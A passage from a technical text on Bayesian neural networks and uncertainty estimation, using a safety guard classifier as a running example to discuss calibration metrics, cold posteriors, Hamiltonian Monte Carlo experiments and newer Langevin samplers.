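That percentage is an average over many possible data distributions, but a deployed guard operates under only one. Suppose a guard has a single weight θ, the share of all messages that are unsafe, with a uniform prior. If its training data consist of eight messages, all safe, the posterior mean of θ is 1/10, so the guard gives every new message a 0.1 probability of being unsafe. If θ is actually 0.3, then 30% of those messages are unsafe, even though none of the assumptions is false. The chance of drawing eight safe messages in a row would have been about 6%. The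 0.1 is correct on average over all the values of θ that could have produced those labels, but the operator never observes that average.

Cai and colleagues similarly show that, in a Gaussian model, exact posterior intervals lose their nominal coverage if the simulation draws the true values from the posterior for one dataset instead of from the prior. *The fine print on tempered posteriors* (2023) argues that judging Bayesian models by observed frequencies is enough to explain why practitioners end up adjusting the temperature. In the one-weight guard, the problem fades as data accumulate, since the posterior mean would be close to θ after a thousand messages. It persists where data are scarce, which is where an operator most needs the uncertainty estimate.

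### What breaks the proof

If the likelihood is wrong, the posterior is not calibrated even on average. For example, the usual training loss treats labels as independent, so if the training set contains ten near-copies of every message, the posterior is as narrow as it would be with ten times as many separate messages.

A wrong prior matters most in the shallow directions, where the data don't correct it. If the prior keeps the weights too close to zero, all the samples may give the same wrong answer. Bieringer and colleagues warn about this combination of a narrow posterior and a large bias.

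The equation P(y = 1 | x, D) = m holds for each x separately, so it still holds when the mix of messages changes. It fails if the relation between messages and labels changes, for instance when the operator adopts a new policy on self-harm. It also fails if the choice of message depends on its true label, as when someone rewrites a harmful request until the guard scores it as safe. Real networks satisfy the proof's assumptions only roughly, so a change in the mix alone can also worsen their calibration. Errors that cancelled on the old messages may not cancel on the new ones.

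Engineers can test part of this chain by simulation. They draw weights from the prior, generate labels from those weights, run the sampler on the labels, and check the rank of the true value among the samples. If the sampler is exact, every rank is equally likely. But the simulated labels come from the assumed model, and *Some models are useful, but how do we know which ones?* (2022) points out that the check gives no information about the sampler's reliability when that model is wrong. The check also requires repeating the training run many times.

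### How a temperature of 0.1 turns 95% into 46%

Temperature has an effect that can be worked out exactly in a simple case. Let n observations have an unknown mean θ and Gaussian noise of known variance σ², and give θ a flat prior, which treats all values alike. The loss is the sum of squared errors divided by 2σ², so T = 1 gives the posterior: a Gaussian centred on the sample mean ȳ with variance σ²/n. At temperature T the centre stays where it is and the variance becomes Tσ²/n. The nominal 95% interval is therefore

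ȳ ± 1.96 × √T × σ/√n

The sample mean differs from θ by a Gaussian error with standard deviation σ/√n, regardless of the temperature T. So the interval contains θ exactly when this error, divided by σ/√n, lies between −1.96√T and 1.96√T.

| Temperature T | Half-width in units of σ/√n | Interval coverage of the nominal 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.20 | 16% |
| 0.1 | 0.62 | 46% |
| 0.5 | 1.39 | 83% |
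| 1 | 1.96 | 95% |
| 2 | 2.77 | 99.4% |

At T = 0.1, more than half of the nominal 95% intervals exclude the true value. More data don't help, because the sample size n cancels out of the coverage calculation. Counting every observation ten times has the same effect as setting T = 0.1, since it multiplies the loss by ten.

A test on new observations would hardly detect the problem. Suppose n = 100 and an engineer predicts the next observation by adding noise of variance σ² to the samples at T = 0.1. The predicted variance is 1.001σ², when it should be 1.01σ². Nominal 95% intervals cover the next observation 94.9% of the time, but those for the mean have only 46% coverage. The observation noise hides the error in the estimated uncertainty about the mean. The same can happen with a guard, because we observe only annotators' labels, not the true probability that a message is unsafe. Good calibration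 on labels is therefore weak evidence that the disagreement among sampled networks is the right size.

Cai and colleagues corrected a case much like this one. They deliberately made a Gaussian posterior three times too narrow, which corresponds to a temperature of about 0.11, and used simulations to find how much to widen the intervals. Widening the 95% intervals by a factor of 3.10 brought their coverage to 95.2%. The simulations used the true prior and likelihood, which nobody has for a guard model.

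T = 1 is the right choice only if the rest of the setup is right, including the prior, the likelihood and any approximation of the posterior. *Simulation-based population inference of LISA's Galactic binaries* (2025), a study of gravitational-wave sources, found that two approximate posteriors were too wide and needed temperatures of 0.62 and 0.72. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) shows that a distribution at T below 1 can be the exact posterior for a different prior and likelihood, so lowering T may compensate for a poor choice of either.

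### Bounds on the average error

PAC-Bayes theory connects Gibbs distributions to performance on new data without assuming a correct prior or likelihood. A PAC-Bayes bound is an upper limit on the average error that networks drawn from a distribution make on new queries. The bound holds with high probability over the choice of training set if the new queries come from the same source as the training data. It is low when the networks fit the training data well and their distribution is not too far from the prior.

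Maurer, Mirzaei and Pontil (2026), in *Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime*, express that distance through the training loss at higher temperatures. They use the average loss and an inverse temperature β, which for n examples corresponds to a temperature of n/β on the total loss. Let ℓ(γ) be the mean training loss of networks drawn at inverse temperature γ. The Kullback-Leibler divergence of the Gibbs distribution from the prior is then

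KL = ∫₀^β [ℓ(γ) − ℓ(β)] dγ

or the area between the loss curve and its final level. For a loss between 0 and 1, if an engineer draws a network that fits the training set perfectly and A is the whole area under the curve, then with probability at least 1 − δ its average loss on new queries is at most

2 × (A + ln(2√n/δ)) / n

With 8,000 examples, δ = 0.05 and an area of 400, this comes to about 0.10.

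The formula explains how a network can memorize random labels without the bound wrongly predicting success on new ones. Memorizing random labels takes a much lower temperature, so the loss stays high for longer and the area is larger. Maurer and colleagues tested this by training networks with SGLD to tell 0–4 from 5–9 in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. With 8,000 correctly labelled examples, the training error had dropped to 0.17 by β = 500 (temperature 16). With random labels, it took β = 64,000 (temperature 0.125) to reach about 0.1. The bound for random labels was still above 0.5 at that point, which is correct because no classifier can predict random labels better than chance. For the true labels, the bound was only slightly above the test error.

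These bounds are not rigorous guarantees. The theory would have required step sizes of around 10⁻⁷, so Maurer and colleagues rescaled the area by a factor fitted on the random labels (0.77 for MNIST). They call this step calibration, but it is unrelated to the calibration of probabilities. On the full ten-digit task, one network had a test error of 3.4% and a bound of 24.7%.

Even a tight, rigorous bound on the error would not help to decide which queries to escalate, because it averages over queries and networks. Suppose ten sampled guards each misjudge 10% of messages. Their average error, and the best possible bound on it, is then 10% regardless of how their errors overlap. If they all misjudge the same messages, they never disagree, so checking for disagreement reveals no errors. If they instead split five against five on 20% of messages and are all right on the rest, they disagree on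 exactly the messages that need a human.

### Reliability diagrams and ECE

Engineers usually measure calibration on labelled data by sorting predictions into bins by confidence, such as 0.8 to 0.9 and 0.9 to 1. A reliability diagram plots the accuracy in each bin against its average confidence, and a perfectly calibrated classifier gives a diagonal line. Guo and colleagues note that the diagram doesn't show how many predictions each bin contains, so a large gap between accuracy and confidence may involve thousands of predictions or only a few.

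The expected calibration error turns the diagram into one number by weighting each gap by the size of its bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b. The result depends on the bins, and it can err in both directions.

Wide bins can hide calibration errors. Suppose half the predictions in a bin have confidence 0.92 and are right 98% of the time, and the other half have confidence 0.98 and are right 92% of the time. The bin's average confidence and its accuracy are both 95%, so it contributes nothing to the ECE, although every prediction in it is off by 6 percentage points. Kumar and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, binning can only lower the measured error. For an image classifier they had already recalibrated, they measured a calibration error of about 0.02 with 15 bins and at least twice that with finer bins.

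Small samples have the opposite effect and inflate the measured ECE. If a bin holds 20 predictions with confidence 0.9 and the classifier is perfectly calibrated, the observed accuracy will still differ from 0.9 by about 5 percentage points on average, by chance. Because the ECE uses absolute gaps, these differences do not cancel across bins. A perfectly calibrated guard tested on 300 messages in 15 such bins would have a measured ECE of about 5%.

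For squared errors, Kumar and colleagues use a good correction from meteorology. It subtracts from each squared gap an estimate of the part due to chance. They prove that with this correction, the number of labelled examples needed grows with the square root of the number of bins, rather than with the number of bins.

### Negative log-likelihood and the Brier score

Two other measures need no bins. For n messages with probabilities p_i of being unsafe and labels y_i (1 for unsafe, 0 for safe), they are

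NLL = −(1/n) × Σ [y_i ln p_i + (1 − y_i) ln(1 − p_i)]

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (p_i − y_i)²

Both are proper scores: reporting the true probabilities gives the best expected score, so an engineer can't do better by reporting something else, such as the average frequency for every input. Kumar and colleagues note that the Brier score is the sum of the squared calibration error and a second term, which measures how much the labels vary among inputs with the same reported probability. If half the pictures in a set are cats and half are dogs, a classifier that gives every picture a 0.5 probability of being a cat has no calibration error, but its second term is 0.25.

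Scores such as negative log-likelihood (NLL) combine several things in one number, so it can be hard to tell why a score improved. A better NLL may come from higher accuracy, better calibration, or better separation of easy queries from hard ones. NLL can also get worse while accuracy improves. Guo and colleagues trained an image classifier whose NLL got worse late in training while its test error fell from 29% to 27%. Once a network classifies nearly all the training examples correctly, further training can still reduce the loss by raising the network's confidence, which makes it overconfident on new examples.

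The NLL penalizes extreme errors much more heavily than the Brier score does. If a guard assigns an unsafe message a 0.001 probability of being unsafe, that message adds 6.9 to the sum in the NLL, and a probability of exactly zero makes the sum infinite. In the Brier score, each message adds at most 1 to the sum. If one message in a thousand is unsafe, a guard that reports zero for every message gets a Brier score of 0.001, which looks excellent even though the guard catches nothing.

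Neither score can assess mutual information, because mutual information isn't a probability. An operator who wants to escalate when the networks disagree needs a ranking measure to test whether that works.

### Interval coverage

When the output is a number with an interval around it, the natural check is coverage, the share of 95% intervals that contain the true value. Very wide intervals almost always contain it, so the width needs reporting as well. Intervals of moderate width can still have the right coverage on average but be badly wrong in particular cases.

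Lee, Nicholls and Ryder (2018), in *Calibration procedures for approximate Bayesian credible sets*, give an extreme example. The true value comes from a standard normal prior, and there is one observation y of it, with noise of variance 1. The sampler ignores y and always returns samples from the prior. Its 95% interval therefore always runs from −1.96 to 1.96, and 95% of true values lie inside because they also come from the prior. This sampler would pass the simulation check described earlier if the check used only the true value's rank among the samples. But the probability that the interval contains the true value falls as the observation becomes more surprising, from 99% when y = 0 to 74% when y = 3 and 48% when y = 4.

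### Measures of ranking

To abstain well, a system needs higher uncertainty on the queries it would get wrong. The AUROC for errors measures this directly. For an uncertainty score u it is

AUROC = P(u is higher for a random error than for a random correct answer) + ½ P(the two are equal)

AUROC for error detection applies to any score, including mutual information, and rescaling the score doesn't change it. But it ignores how often the classifier is wrong. A guard model that misclassifies half of all messages can have an AUROC of 0.9, while one that misclassifies 1% can have an AUROC of 0.7, even though the second lets through far fewer errors at most thresholds.

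The curve of error against answer rate includes both aspects. For each threshold, the system answers the queries with uncertainty below it, and the curve shows

error = number answered wrongly / number answered

An operator who knows the tolerable error rate can read from the risk-coverage curve how many queries the system would answer. Researchers usually summarize the curve by the area under it (AURC). *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) argues that this area depends too heavily on a few confident errors. When the system answers only a handful of queries, a single error makes up a large fraction of them. With 1,000 queries, an error on the most confident answer adds nearly eleven times as much to the area as an error on the 500th. Yet a system that answers 80% of queries would make both errors, and they would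 do equal harm.

In one comparison on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the AURC preferred a method with lower accuracy and worse ranking. The better method had four very confident errors out of 446, on images that were ambiguous or mislabelled. Traub and colleagues propose dividing by the number of all queries instead of the number answered. The area under the resulting curve, the AUGRC, is the rate of undetected errors averaged over answer rates, and for accuracy a it equals

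AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)²

In a test of 13 confidence scores, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of six datasets. Both measures average over thresholds that no operator would use, so they are better suited to comparing methods than to approving a particular system.

### Why calibration is not enough

A classifier that answers yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time and reports a confidence of 0.9 on every query has an ECE of zero. But its confidence gives no reason to escalate one query rather than another, so the AUROC is 0.5, and the error rate stays at 10% however many queries the classifier declines.

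The table compares it with two classifiers that have the same accuracy but divide the queries into two groups. Both are right 99% of the time on 80% of the queries and 54% of the time on the other 20%. One reports these percentages correctly, and the other exaggerates them.

| Reported confidence | ECE | Brier score | NLL | AUROC for errors | Error at an answer rate of 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
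| 0.9 on every query | 0 | 0.090 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 10% |
| 0.99 on easy queries, 0.54 on hard ones | 0 | 0.058 | 0.18 | 0.9 | 1% |
| 0.999 on easy queries, 0.9 on hard ones | 7.9% | 0.084 | 0.28 | 0.9 | 1% |

An operator who chose by ECE alone would have no reason to prefer the honest two-group classifier to the constant one, and would reject the exaggerating classifier even though it identifies the hard queries well. The exaggeration does cause problems if the operator takes the confidence at face value when setting the threshold. An operator willing to accept a 10% risk of error per query would then accept every answer with a reported confidence of at least 0.9, including answers to queries on which the classifier is barely better than chance.

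### Subgroups and rare, dangerous queries

Calibration on average can also hide large errors for particular kinds of queries. Suppose a guard reports a confidence of 0.9 on messages in English and in Swahili, equally often, and is right 98% of the time in English and 82% in Swahili. The ECE is zero. Calibration within subgroups is the stricter requirement that, for each group G,

P(unsafe | m = q and the message belongs to G) = q

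The exact posterior satisfies this for every group identifiable from the message, because the equation in the proof holds for each message separately. If the prior or likelihood is wrong, that guarantee no longer holds, even when the overall ECE is good.

The groups that matter most for safety may be too small to affect an average much. Suppose the guard scores 100,000 messages. It gives 80,000 of them a score of 0.02, and 2% of those are unsafe. It also gives 0.02 to another 500 messages that contain disguised requests about self-harm, but 60% of these are unsafe. If the guard is perfectly calibrated on everything else, the 500 messages raise its ECE to only 0.3%, even though 300 unsafe messages pass instead of the 10 expected from their scores.

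For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues suggest looking at the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin. It wouldn't catch this failure because the disguised requests share a bin with 80,000 ordinary messages, and the gap for the whole bin is only 0.4 percentage points. To find the problem, somebody would have to suspect that the group exists and label enough of its messages to test it separately. An uncertainty estimate that rose on unfamiliar messages might flag the disguised requests without anyone naming the group in advance.

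### Temperature scaling

The cheapest way to improve calibration leaves the weights alone. Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues introduced for neural networks, divides the network's scores by a constant τ before converting them into probabilities. For the guard with scores z₁ and z₂, this gives

p(unsafe) = exp(z₁/τ) / (exp(z₁/τ) + exp(z₂/τ))

Engineers choose τ to minimize the NLL on labelled data that the network wasn't trained on. Despite the name, τ is unrelated to the temperature T of the Gibbs distribution, because it only rescales the output of one finished network. With τ = 2, the probability for the painkiller question that had 0.03 rises to 0.15.

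Guo and colleagues found that this single constant often worked better than more elaborate corrections, and it takes almost no computation. Gillis and Trappenberg describe such corrections as a strong baseline for queries like those in the training data, but say they help less under distribution shift. Kumar and colleagues found that models corrected this way were less well calibrated than earlier work had reported, because that work used too few bins to detect all of the error.

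One constant can't correct every kind of miscalibration either. For the exaggerating classifier in the table, minimizing the NLL gives τ of about 2, which lowers the reported confidences from 0.999 and 0.9 to about 0.97 and 0.75. The ECE falls only from 7.9% to about 6%, because the hard queries needed a much larger correction than the easy ones.

A larger limitation is that scaling may not help a model decide when to abstain. *Calibration of Neural Networks* (2023) points out that scaling never changes the predicted label. With two labels, it doesn't change the order of the confidences either, so the AUROC and the curve of error against answer rate stay the same. A familiar message and an unfamiliar one that both scored 0.03 still have equal scores after scaling.

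A model average can separate those two messages, because sampled guards that agree on the familiar one may disagree on the other. Temperature scaling can already make a single overconfident network less confident, so a distribution over weights has to do more than that to justify the extra computation. The model average should therefore be compared with a single network after temperature scaling. If the average is better calibrated but ranks errors no better, the operator could probably have got most of the benefit by adjusting τ.

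## Experiments that sample small networks as exactly as possible

If a model average is badly calibrated, the sampler may have failed to sample accurately from the Gibbs distribution, or the distribution itself may be wrong. Researchers need nearly exact samples to tell which. They can get these only for small networks, and even then the sampling takes an enormous amount of computation.

### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on 512 chips

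The reference experiment is the 2021 study by Izmailov and colleagues, who sampled small image and text classifiers with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC). HMC treats the weights as the position of a ball rolling over a landscape whose height is U. Each iteration gives the ball a random push, follows its path through many small steps, and then accepts or rejects the point where it ends up. At T = 1 the acceptance probability is

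min{1, exp(−[H(end) − H(start)])}, with H = U + ½ × (sum of squared velocities)

If the steps were perfectly accurate, H would stay constant and the algorithm would accept every proposal. The ball keeps its velocity from one step to the next, so a single iteration can move the weights a long way, whereas Langevin steps wander back and forth.

The prior determines how far the ball should roll. If only a Gaussian prior with standard deviation α shaped the landscape, the ball would swing back and forth with period 2πα. After a quarter of a period, πα/2, its position would depend only on the random push, so the new sample would be independent of the old one. The image classifier's prior variance was 1/5, which gives a path length of about 0.70. At a step size of 0.00001, one sample takes about 70,000 gradients, each computed over the whole training set. Larger steps would need fewer gradients,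 but making the steps fifty times larger reduced the average acceptance probability from 72% to 12.5%.

The image classifier was a ResNet-20, a 20-layer network, trained on 40,960 images from CIFAR-10. The researchers spread the computation over 512 TPUs, Google's chips for machine learning, and each sample took about an hour. They ran three chains from different random starts, discarded the first 50 samples of each and kept the next 240, for a total of 720. The run took as much computation as over 60 million epochs (passes through the data) of ordinary training, while training a single ordinary network took 500 epochs. The text classifier was a CNN-LSTM, a small network that reads words in order, and it labelled IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. Three chains gave 1,200 samples.

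The researchers kept the likelihood well defined by replacing batch normalisation and leaving out data augmentation. Batch normalisation makes the prediction for one image depend on the others in its batch. Data augmentation is the usual practice of training on randomly shifted or flipped copies of each image, and leaving it out became important in a dispute over temperature.

### Checking convergence with R-hat

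Nobody can prove that a chain has reached the posterior of a network like this, but several chains that disagree have clearly not all reached it. The R-hat statistic measures their disagreement about one quantity, such as the predicted probability that a certain picture shows a cat. For M long chains it is approximately

R-hat ≈ 1 + (1 + 1/M) × (variance of the chains' means) / (average variance within a chain)

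If every chain covers the same range, the chains' means nearly coincide and R-hat is close to 1. If one chain of guard models averages 0.99 on the painkiller question and another averages 0.01, each with a standard deviation of 0.01, R-hat is above 7,000. A common cutoff is 1.1. With three chains, R-hat reaches that cutoff when the standard deviation of the chains' means is about a quarter of the standard deviation within a chain.

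About 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98% on IMDB had an R-hat below 1.1. Each CIFAR-10 image has ten predicted probabilities, one per class, so the remaining 9% could affect more than 9% of the images. Most individual weights also had an R-hat below 1.1, but some had very large R-hats. Those matter less for an operator, because quite different weights can compute the same function.

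With the computing budget held fixed, two or three chains did only slightly better than one. A single chain could therefore find most of the variety in the predictions, even though it is very unlikely to jump between isolated regions. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that the posterior contains connected regions within which the predictions vary widely. This is better evidence against impassable barriers than the low-loss paths between trained networks, because here a sampler moved through the connected regions. However, the sampler needed 70,000 gradients per sample, and SGLD on a normal budget may not explore as far.

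R-hat can't detect a region that every chain has missed, and the researchers acknowledge that such a region could hold most of the probability. The chains also still differed somewhat. One chain's average gave the same label as the average of the other two on only 94% of test images.

### How the samples did on ordinary test data

That 94% is the natural benchmark for methods that need less compute, because a method that agreed with HMC this often would be as close to it as separate HMC runs are to each other. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results, and its last column is the total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of class probabilities), averaged over the test images.

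| Method | Accuracy | Same label as HMC | Distance from HMC's probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC, one chain against the other two | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 |
| SGLD with momentum and a cyclical step size | 89.6% | 92.7% | 0.099 |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 networks | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 |
| One network, ordinary training | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 |

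(Mean-field variational inference approximates the posterior with a separate bell curve for each weight.)

SGLD nearly matched HMC's accuracy with a tiny fraction of the computation, but its predicted probabilities were about one and a half times as far from HMC's as one HMC chain's were from those of the other two. Deep ensembles, which are not designed to sample the posterior, came about as close to HMC's probabilities as SGLD did. An operator who sets a threshold on these probabilities could therefore escalate different queries depending on the method, even if overall accuracy hardly changes.

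HMC also had the best log-likelihood of all the methods on CIFAR-10, IMDB and the harder, hundred-class CIFAR-100. It had no such advantage in calibration. On the two image sets, the single network had the worst ECE and the other methods, including HMC, were comparable. On IMDB, HMC was comparable with the rest. The paper charts these comparisons without printing the values. For a shorter IMDB run, with 80 samples from one chain, it reports an accuracy of 86.6%, a negative log-likelihood of 0.311 and an ECE of 2.9%.

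On CIFAR-10, the calibration curves show that the single network was very overconfident. Every other method, including HMC, was underconfident, meaning it was right more often than its confidence implied. Deep ensembles and mean-field variational inference came closest to perfect calibration, although they were the two methods furthest from HMC apart from the single network. Getting closer to the posterior therefore did not improve calibration on this task, presumably because the assumed prior or likelihood was somewhat wrong. Underconfidence is the safer error for a guard model, but it would send more messages to human reviewers than necessary.

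The baselines left out a single network with temperature scaling, so the results don't show how much of the gain in ECE required a distribution over weights.

Averaging helped because the sampled networks were individually overconfident but disagreed with each other. For some test images, some HMC samples gave the true class a probability near 1 and others gave it a probability near 0, so the average was reasonable. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that a wide prior favours networks with extreme probabilities, and that the training data don't correct this because such networks can fit the data perfectly. Mutual information is high on images where the samples disagree, so an operator could escalate them even when a single network gives a confident prediction.

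A smaller test compared HMC with SWAG (stochastic weight averaging Gaussian), which takes much less compute to produce a spread of weights. SWAG records the weights at intervals late in an SGD run, fits a Gaussian to them and samples networks from it. On five small regression datasets, using networks with one hidden layer of 50 neurons, HMC did at least as well as the alternatives in almost every comparison. On the Boston housing data, SWAG had a slightly lower error but a much worse log-likelihood, which means it estimated its uncertainty poorly despite predicting well. This is unsurprising because SWAG's spread comes from batch noise around one solution.

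HMC did much worse on corrupted images, which belong with the experiments on distribution shift.

### The cold posterior dispute

All of these HMC results are at T = 1, the setting that Bayes' rule prescribes. A year earlier, *How Good Is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (Wenzel et al., 2020) had reported that the model average at T = 1 was worse than a single network from ordinary training, and that lowering the temperature improved it a lot. Those experiments also used a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and a CNN-LSTM on IMDB. Researchers call distributions with T below 1 cold posteriors. If they are necessary, something in the standard Bayesian setup is wrong, and an operator has no principled default for T.

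Izmailov and colleagues traced most of the effect on CIFAR-10 to data augmentation. They ran Wenzel and colleagues' code with augmentation on and off, and with two kinds of normalisation.

| Normalisation | Augmentation | Accuracy at T = 1 | Accuracy at T = 0.1 | NLL at T = 1 | NLL at T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | yes | 87.5% | 91.1% | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Filter response | yes | 85.5% | 89.6% | 0.43 | 0.32 |
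| Batch | no | 86.9% | 85.2% | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Filter response | no | 84.3% | 80.8% | 0.47 | 0.57 |

Cooling helps with augmentation, but without it cooling hurts whichever normalisation the network uses. A plausible reason is that augmentation shows the network many versions of each image, while the loss counts each image only once. If K versions carried as much information as K separate images, the loss term would be K times too small, and T = 1/K would correct it. Shifted copies of one image carry much less information than that, so the right temperature is between 1/K and 1, but its exact value is unknown.

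Even as an artefact of augmentation, the effect matters in practice, because an engineer who wants an accurate classifier will use augmentation, and the best result in the table, 91.1%, comes from combining it with a cold posterior. The experiment compared only two temperatures and used an approximate sampler. The researchers varied the temperature under HMC, from 0.03 to 10, but only on IMDB. There T = 1 gave the best accuracy and log-likelihood, and colder posteriors had a slightly better ECE.

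Laurence Aitchison proposed a different cause in *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks* (2020). Benchmark labels are cleaner than the likelihood implies, because dataset builders drop images on which annotators disagree. Suppose an image enters the dataset only if S annotators independently give it the same label. If each chooses that label with probability p, all S do so with probability p^S, so the loss should be −S ln p. Ordinary training uses −ln p, which understates the evidence by a factor of S. With three annotators, the loss term should have a temperature of 1/3.

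This account would explain why HMC was underconfident on CIFAR-10, since a posterior that assumes noisier labels than the data contain will give predictions that are too uncertain. It fits the table less well, because T = 0.1 made results worse in the runs without augmentation, even though their labels were just as curated as those in the runs with it. Mild cooling, say to T = 0.5, might still have helped, but it wasn't tested. The question matters for guard models because a developer who keeps only the messages on which all annotators agree creates this mismatch between assumed and actual label noise.

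Wenzel and colleagues suspected that the Gaussian prior caused the cold posterior effect. Izmailov and colleagues found little support for that on IMDB, where replacing the Gaussian prior with a heavier-tailed logistic one lowered the ECE from 2.9% to 2.4% and raised accuracy from 86.6% to 86.9%. Their Bayesian networks beat ordinary training at every Gaussian prior width they tried, although very narrow priors did less well. In *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited* (2022), Fortuin and colleagues based their priors on the weights of networks trained in the ordinary way. These priors weakened the cold posterior effect in fully connected networks but slightly strengthened it in ResNets.

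An approximate sampler can also create the effect by itself. In the one-weight example, SGLD produced a variance of 1.58 instead of 1 at T = 1, and the same formula gives 1.05 at T = 0.5. The lower temperature only cancelled the batch noise, but someone who knew only the temperature setting would conclude that the posterior had to be cold. Wenzel and colleagues' own results on IMDB are consistent with this, since T = 1 worked well with large batches, which add less noise.

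These causes can operate together, and for a deployed model nobody will know how much each one contributes. The practical approach is to choose T on held-out labelled data, like any other setting.

### Tests with a known answer

R-hat compares chains with each other because the true posterior is unknown. Piccioli, Troiani and Zdeborová (2023) improve on this check in *Gibbs Sampling the Posterior of Neural Networks* by using synthetic labels, which let them start a chain at a point guaranteed to be a fair sample from the posterior.

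They first draw a set of weights w* from the prior, which they call the teacher, and use that network to generate noisy labels for the training inputs. Write D for the resulting dataset. The probability of drawing this pair is

p(w*) p(D | w*) = p(D) p(w* | D)

The left side describes how the researchers generated the data. The right side shows that w* is an exact sample from the posterior given D. A chain that starts at w* is therefore in equilibrium from its first step.

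The test runs a second chain from the usual starting point and tracks a quantity such as the test error in both chains. The second chain can't have reached the posterior before its curve merges with the first chain's. Piccioli and colleagues call the time a chain takes to reach the posterior its thermalisation time, after the physicists' word for reaching equilibrium. They argue that their test gives a higher lower bound on this time than the usual comparisons between chains do. Two ordinary chains can merge because they are stuck in the same wrong place, but a chain that starts from the teacher doesn't start in that place.

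In the earlier example, two equally probable regions of good guard models give the painkiller question 0.99 and 0.01. If ordinary chains always ended up in the first region and never left it, three such chains would have an R-hat near 1 despite missing the second region. In the teacher test, w* would lie in the second region half the time, and the two chains would then never agree. One test would therefore miss the fault half the time, and ten tests with fresh teachers would all miss it about once in a thousand times.

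The labels must be synthetic, as in the simulation check on calibration, and a sampler that settles quickly on synthetic labels may settle slowly on real labels. A pass also applies only to the quantity the researchers tracked.

Izmailov and colleagues ran a simpler test of this kind. They drew a network with three hidden layers from the prior, used it to generate 120 noisy points in three separate intervals, and ran HMC with the correct prior and noise level. Two chains from different starts made almost identical predictions. Uncertainty was low near the data and much higher in the gaps, and the true function stayed within three standard deviations of the mean. This agrees with the theory, whose assumptions held here, but a test on one function can't establish how often such uncertainty ranges contain the truth.

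### Cheaper samplers from 2025 and 2026

HMC is a measuring instrument, and its authors don't recommend it for use in products. The most promising recent attempts to get similar samples at a bearable cost use microcanonical Langevin dynamics. In this method the weights w move at constant speed in a direction u, a vector of length one, and the gradient and the noise only turn that direction:

dw = u dt

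du = (I − uuᵀ) × (−∇U/(d − 1) dt + η dB)

Here d is the number of weights, dB is random noise of strength η, and the factor I − uuᵀ removes the part of the push along u, so the speed can't change. In the limit of small steps, the distribution of the weights converges to the posterior whatever the value of η, whereas in ordinary Langevin dynamics the strength of the noise sets the temperature.

*Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* (Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues, 2025) combines these dynamics with a deep ensemble in a method called MILE. MILE trains several networks in the ordinary way, usually 12, and starts one chain from each. Each chain uses 50,000 steps for tuning and 10,000 more to collect samples. Each step needs two gradients on the full training set, so a chain needs 120,000. The best earlier ensemble of this kind used NUTS, a version of HMC that sets its path length automatically,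 and needed about 1.1 million. MILE also saves work by leaving out the accept-or-reject test, and it limits the resulting error by keeping the steps small.

On a protein dataset with 45,730 examples, sampling with MILE took 20 minutes, compared with 153 for NUTS, on top of 12 minutes to train the initial ensemble. The networks in this benchmark had only about 500 weights. MILE had a better log-likelihood than the deep ensemble it started from on all six of the benchmark's regression datasets, but better calibration on only three. The table gives the root-mean-square gap between nominal and actual coverage over the 50, 75, 90 and 95% intervals.

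| Dataset | Deep ensemble | NUTS ensemble | MILE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoil | 0.077 | 0.083 | 0.086 |
| Bike sharing | 0.125 | 0.080 | 0.081 |
| Concrete | 0.066 | 0.050 | 0.068 |
| Energy | 0.215 | 0.032 | 0.061 |
| Protein | 0.054 | 0.056 | 0.057 |
| Yacht | 0.253 | 0.188 | 0.133 |

On airfoil, concrete and protein, the differences between MILE and the plain ensemble are too small to distinguish from the variation between data splits. On the other three datasets, the ensemble did poorly and sampling helped. The airfoil result shows that log-likelihood can rise without better calibration. MILE's log-likelihood on airfoil rose from 0.02 to 0.61 and its typical prediction error fell by a third, while its calibration stayed about the same, so most of the improvement probably came from better predictions.

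The chains also failed the convergence check, with a version of R-hat that compares different parts of the same chain staying well above 1.1. Sommer and colleagues acknowledge that starting from trained networks and skipping the accept-or-reject step bias the samples. MILE is better described as an improved ensemble than as a replacement for HMC that needs less compute.

The same benchmark included classifiers with up to about 106,000 weights. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, MILE took 81 minutes for a network of 61,706 weights and reached 92.5% accuracy, compared with 91.8% for the deep ensemble. On one IMDB network of about 68,000 weights, it did not improve log-likelihood.

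MILE cannot be used on large training sets because it needs full-data gradients. In *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*, Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026) instead compute the gradients from batches and use the batch noise in place of the injected noise. They prove that this preserves the posterior in the continuous-time limit if the noise is equally strong in every direction, and that unequal noise distorts it. Their method, pSMILE, keeps a running estimate of the noise in each weight's gradient and rescales the weights to even out this noise.

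They measured the remaining error on distributions with known answers in ten dimensions. On a stretched Gaussian with unequal noise, the squared error in the spread of the samples (relative to the natural variation) was 0.245 without the rescaling and 0.038 with it. SGLD's error was 0.184. The rescaling clearly helps, but the full-data method's error was only 0.0001. The running estimate treats each weight separately, so it can't correct noise that is correlated between weights.

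Larger networks needed a further safeguard. After each step, the algorithm measures how much the total energy, which should stay constant, has changed. If the change is among the largest 2% or so, it undoes the step. Without this rule, accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped to 10%, the level of random guessing. The rule replaces an accept-or-reject step but does not guarantee correct sampling, because it rejects steps for large numerical errors and not in the proportions that the posterior requires.

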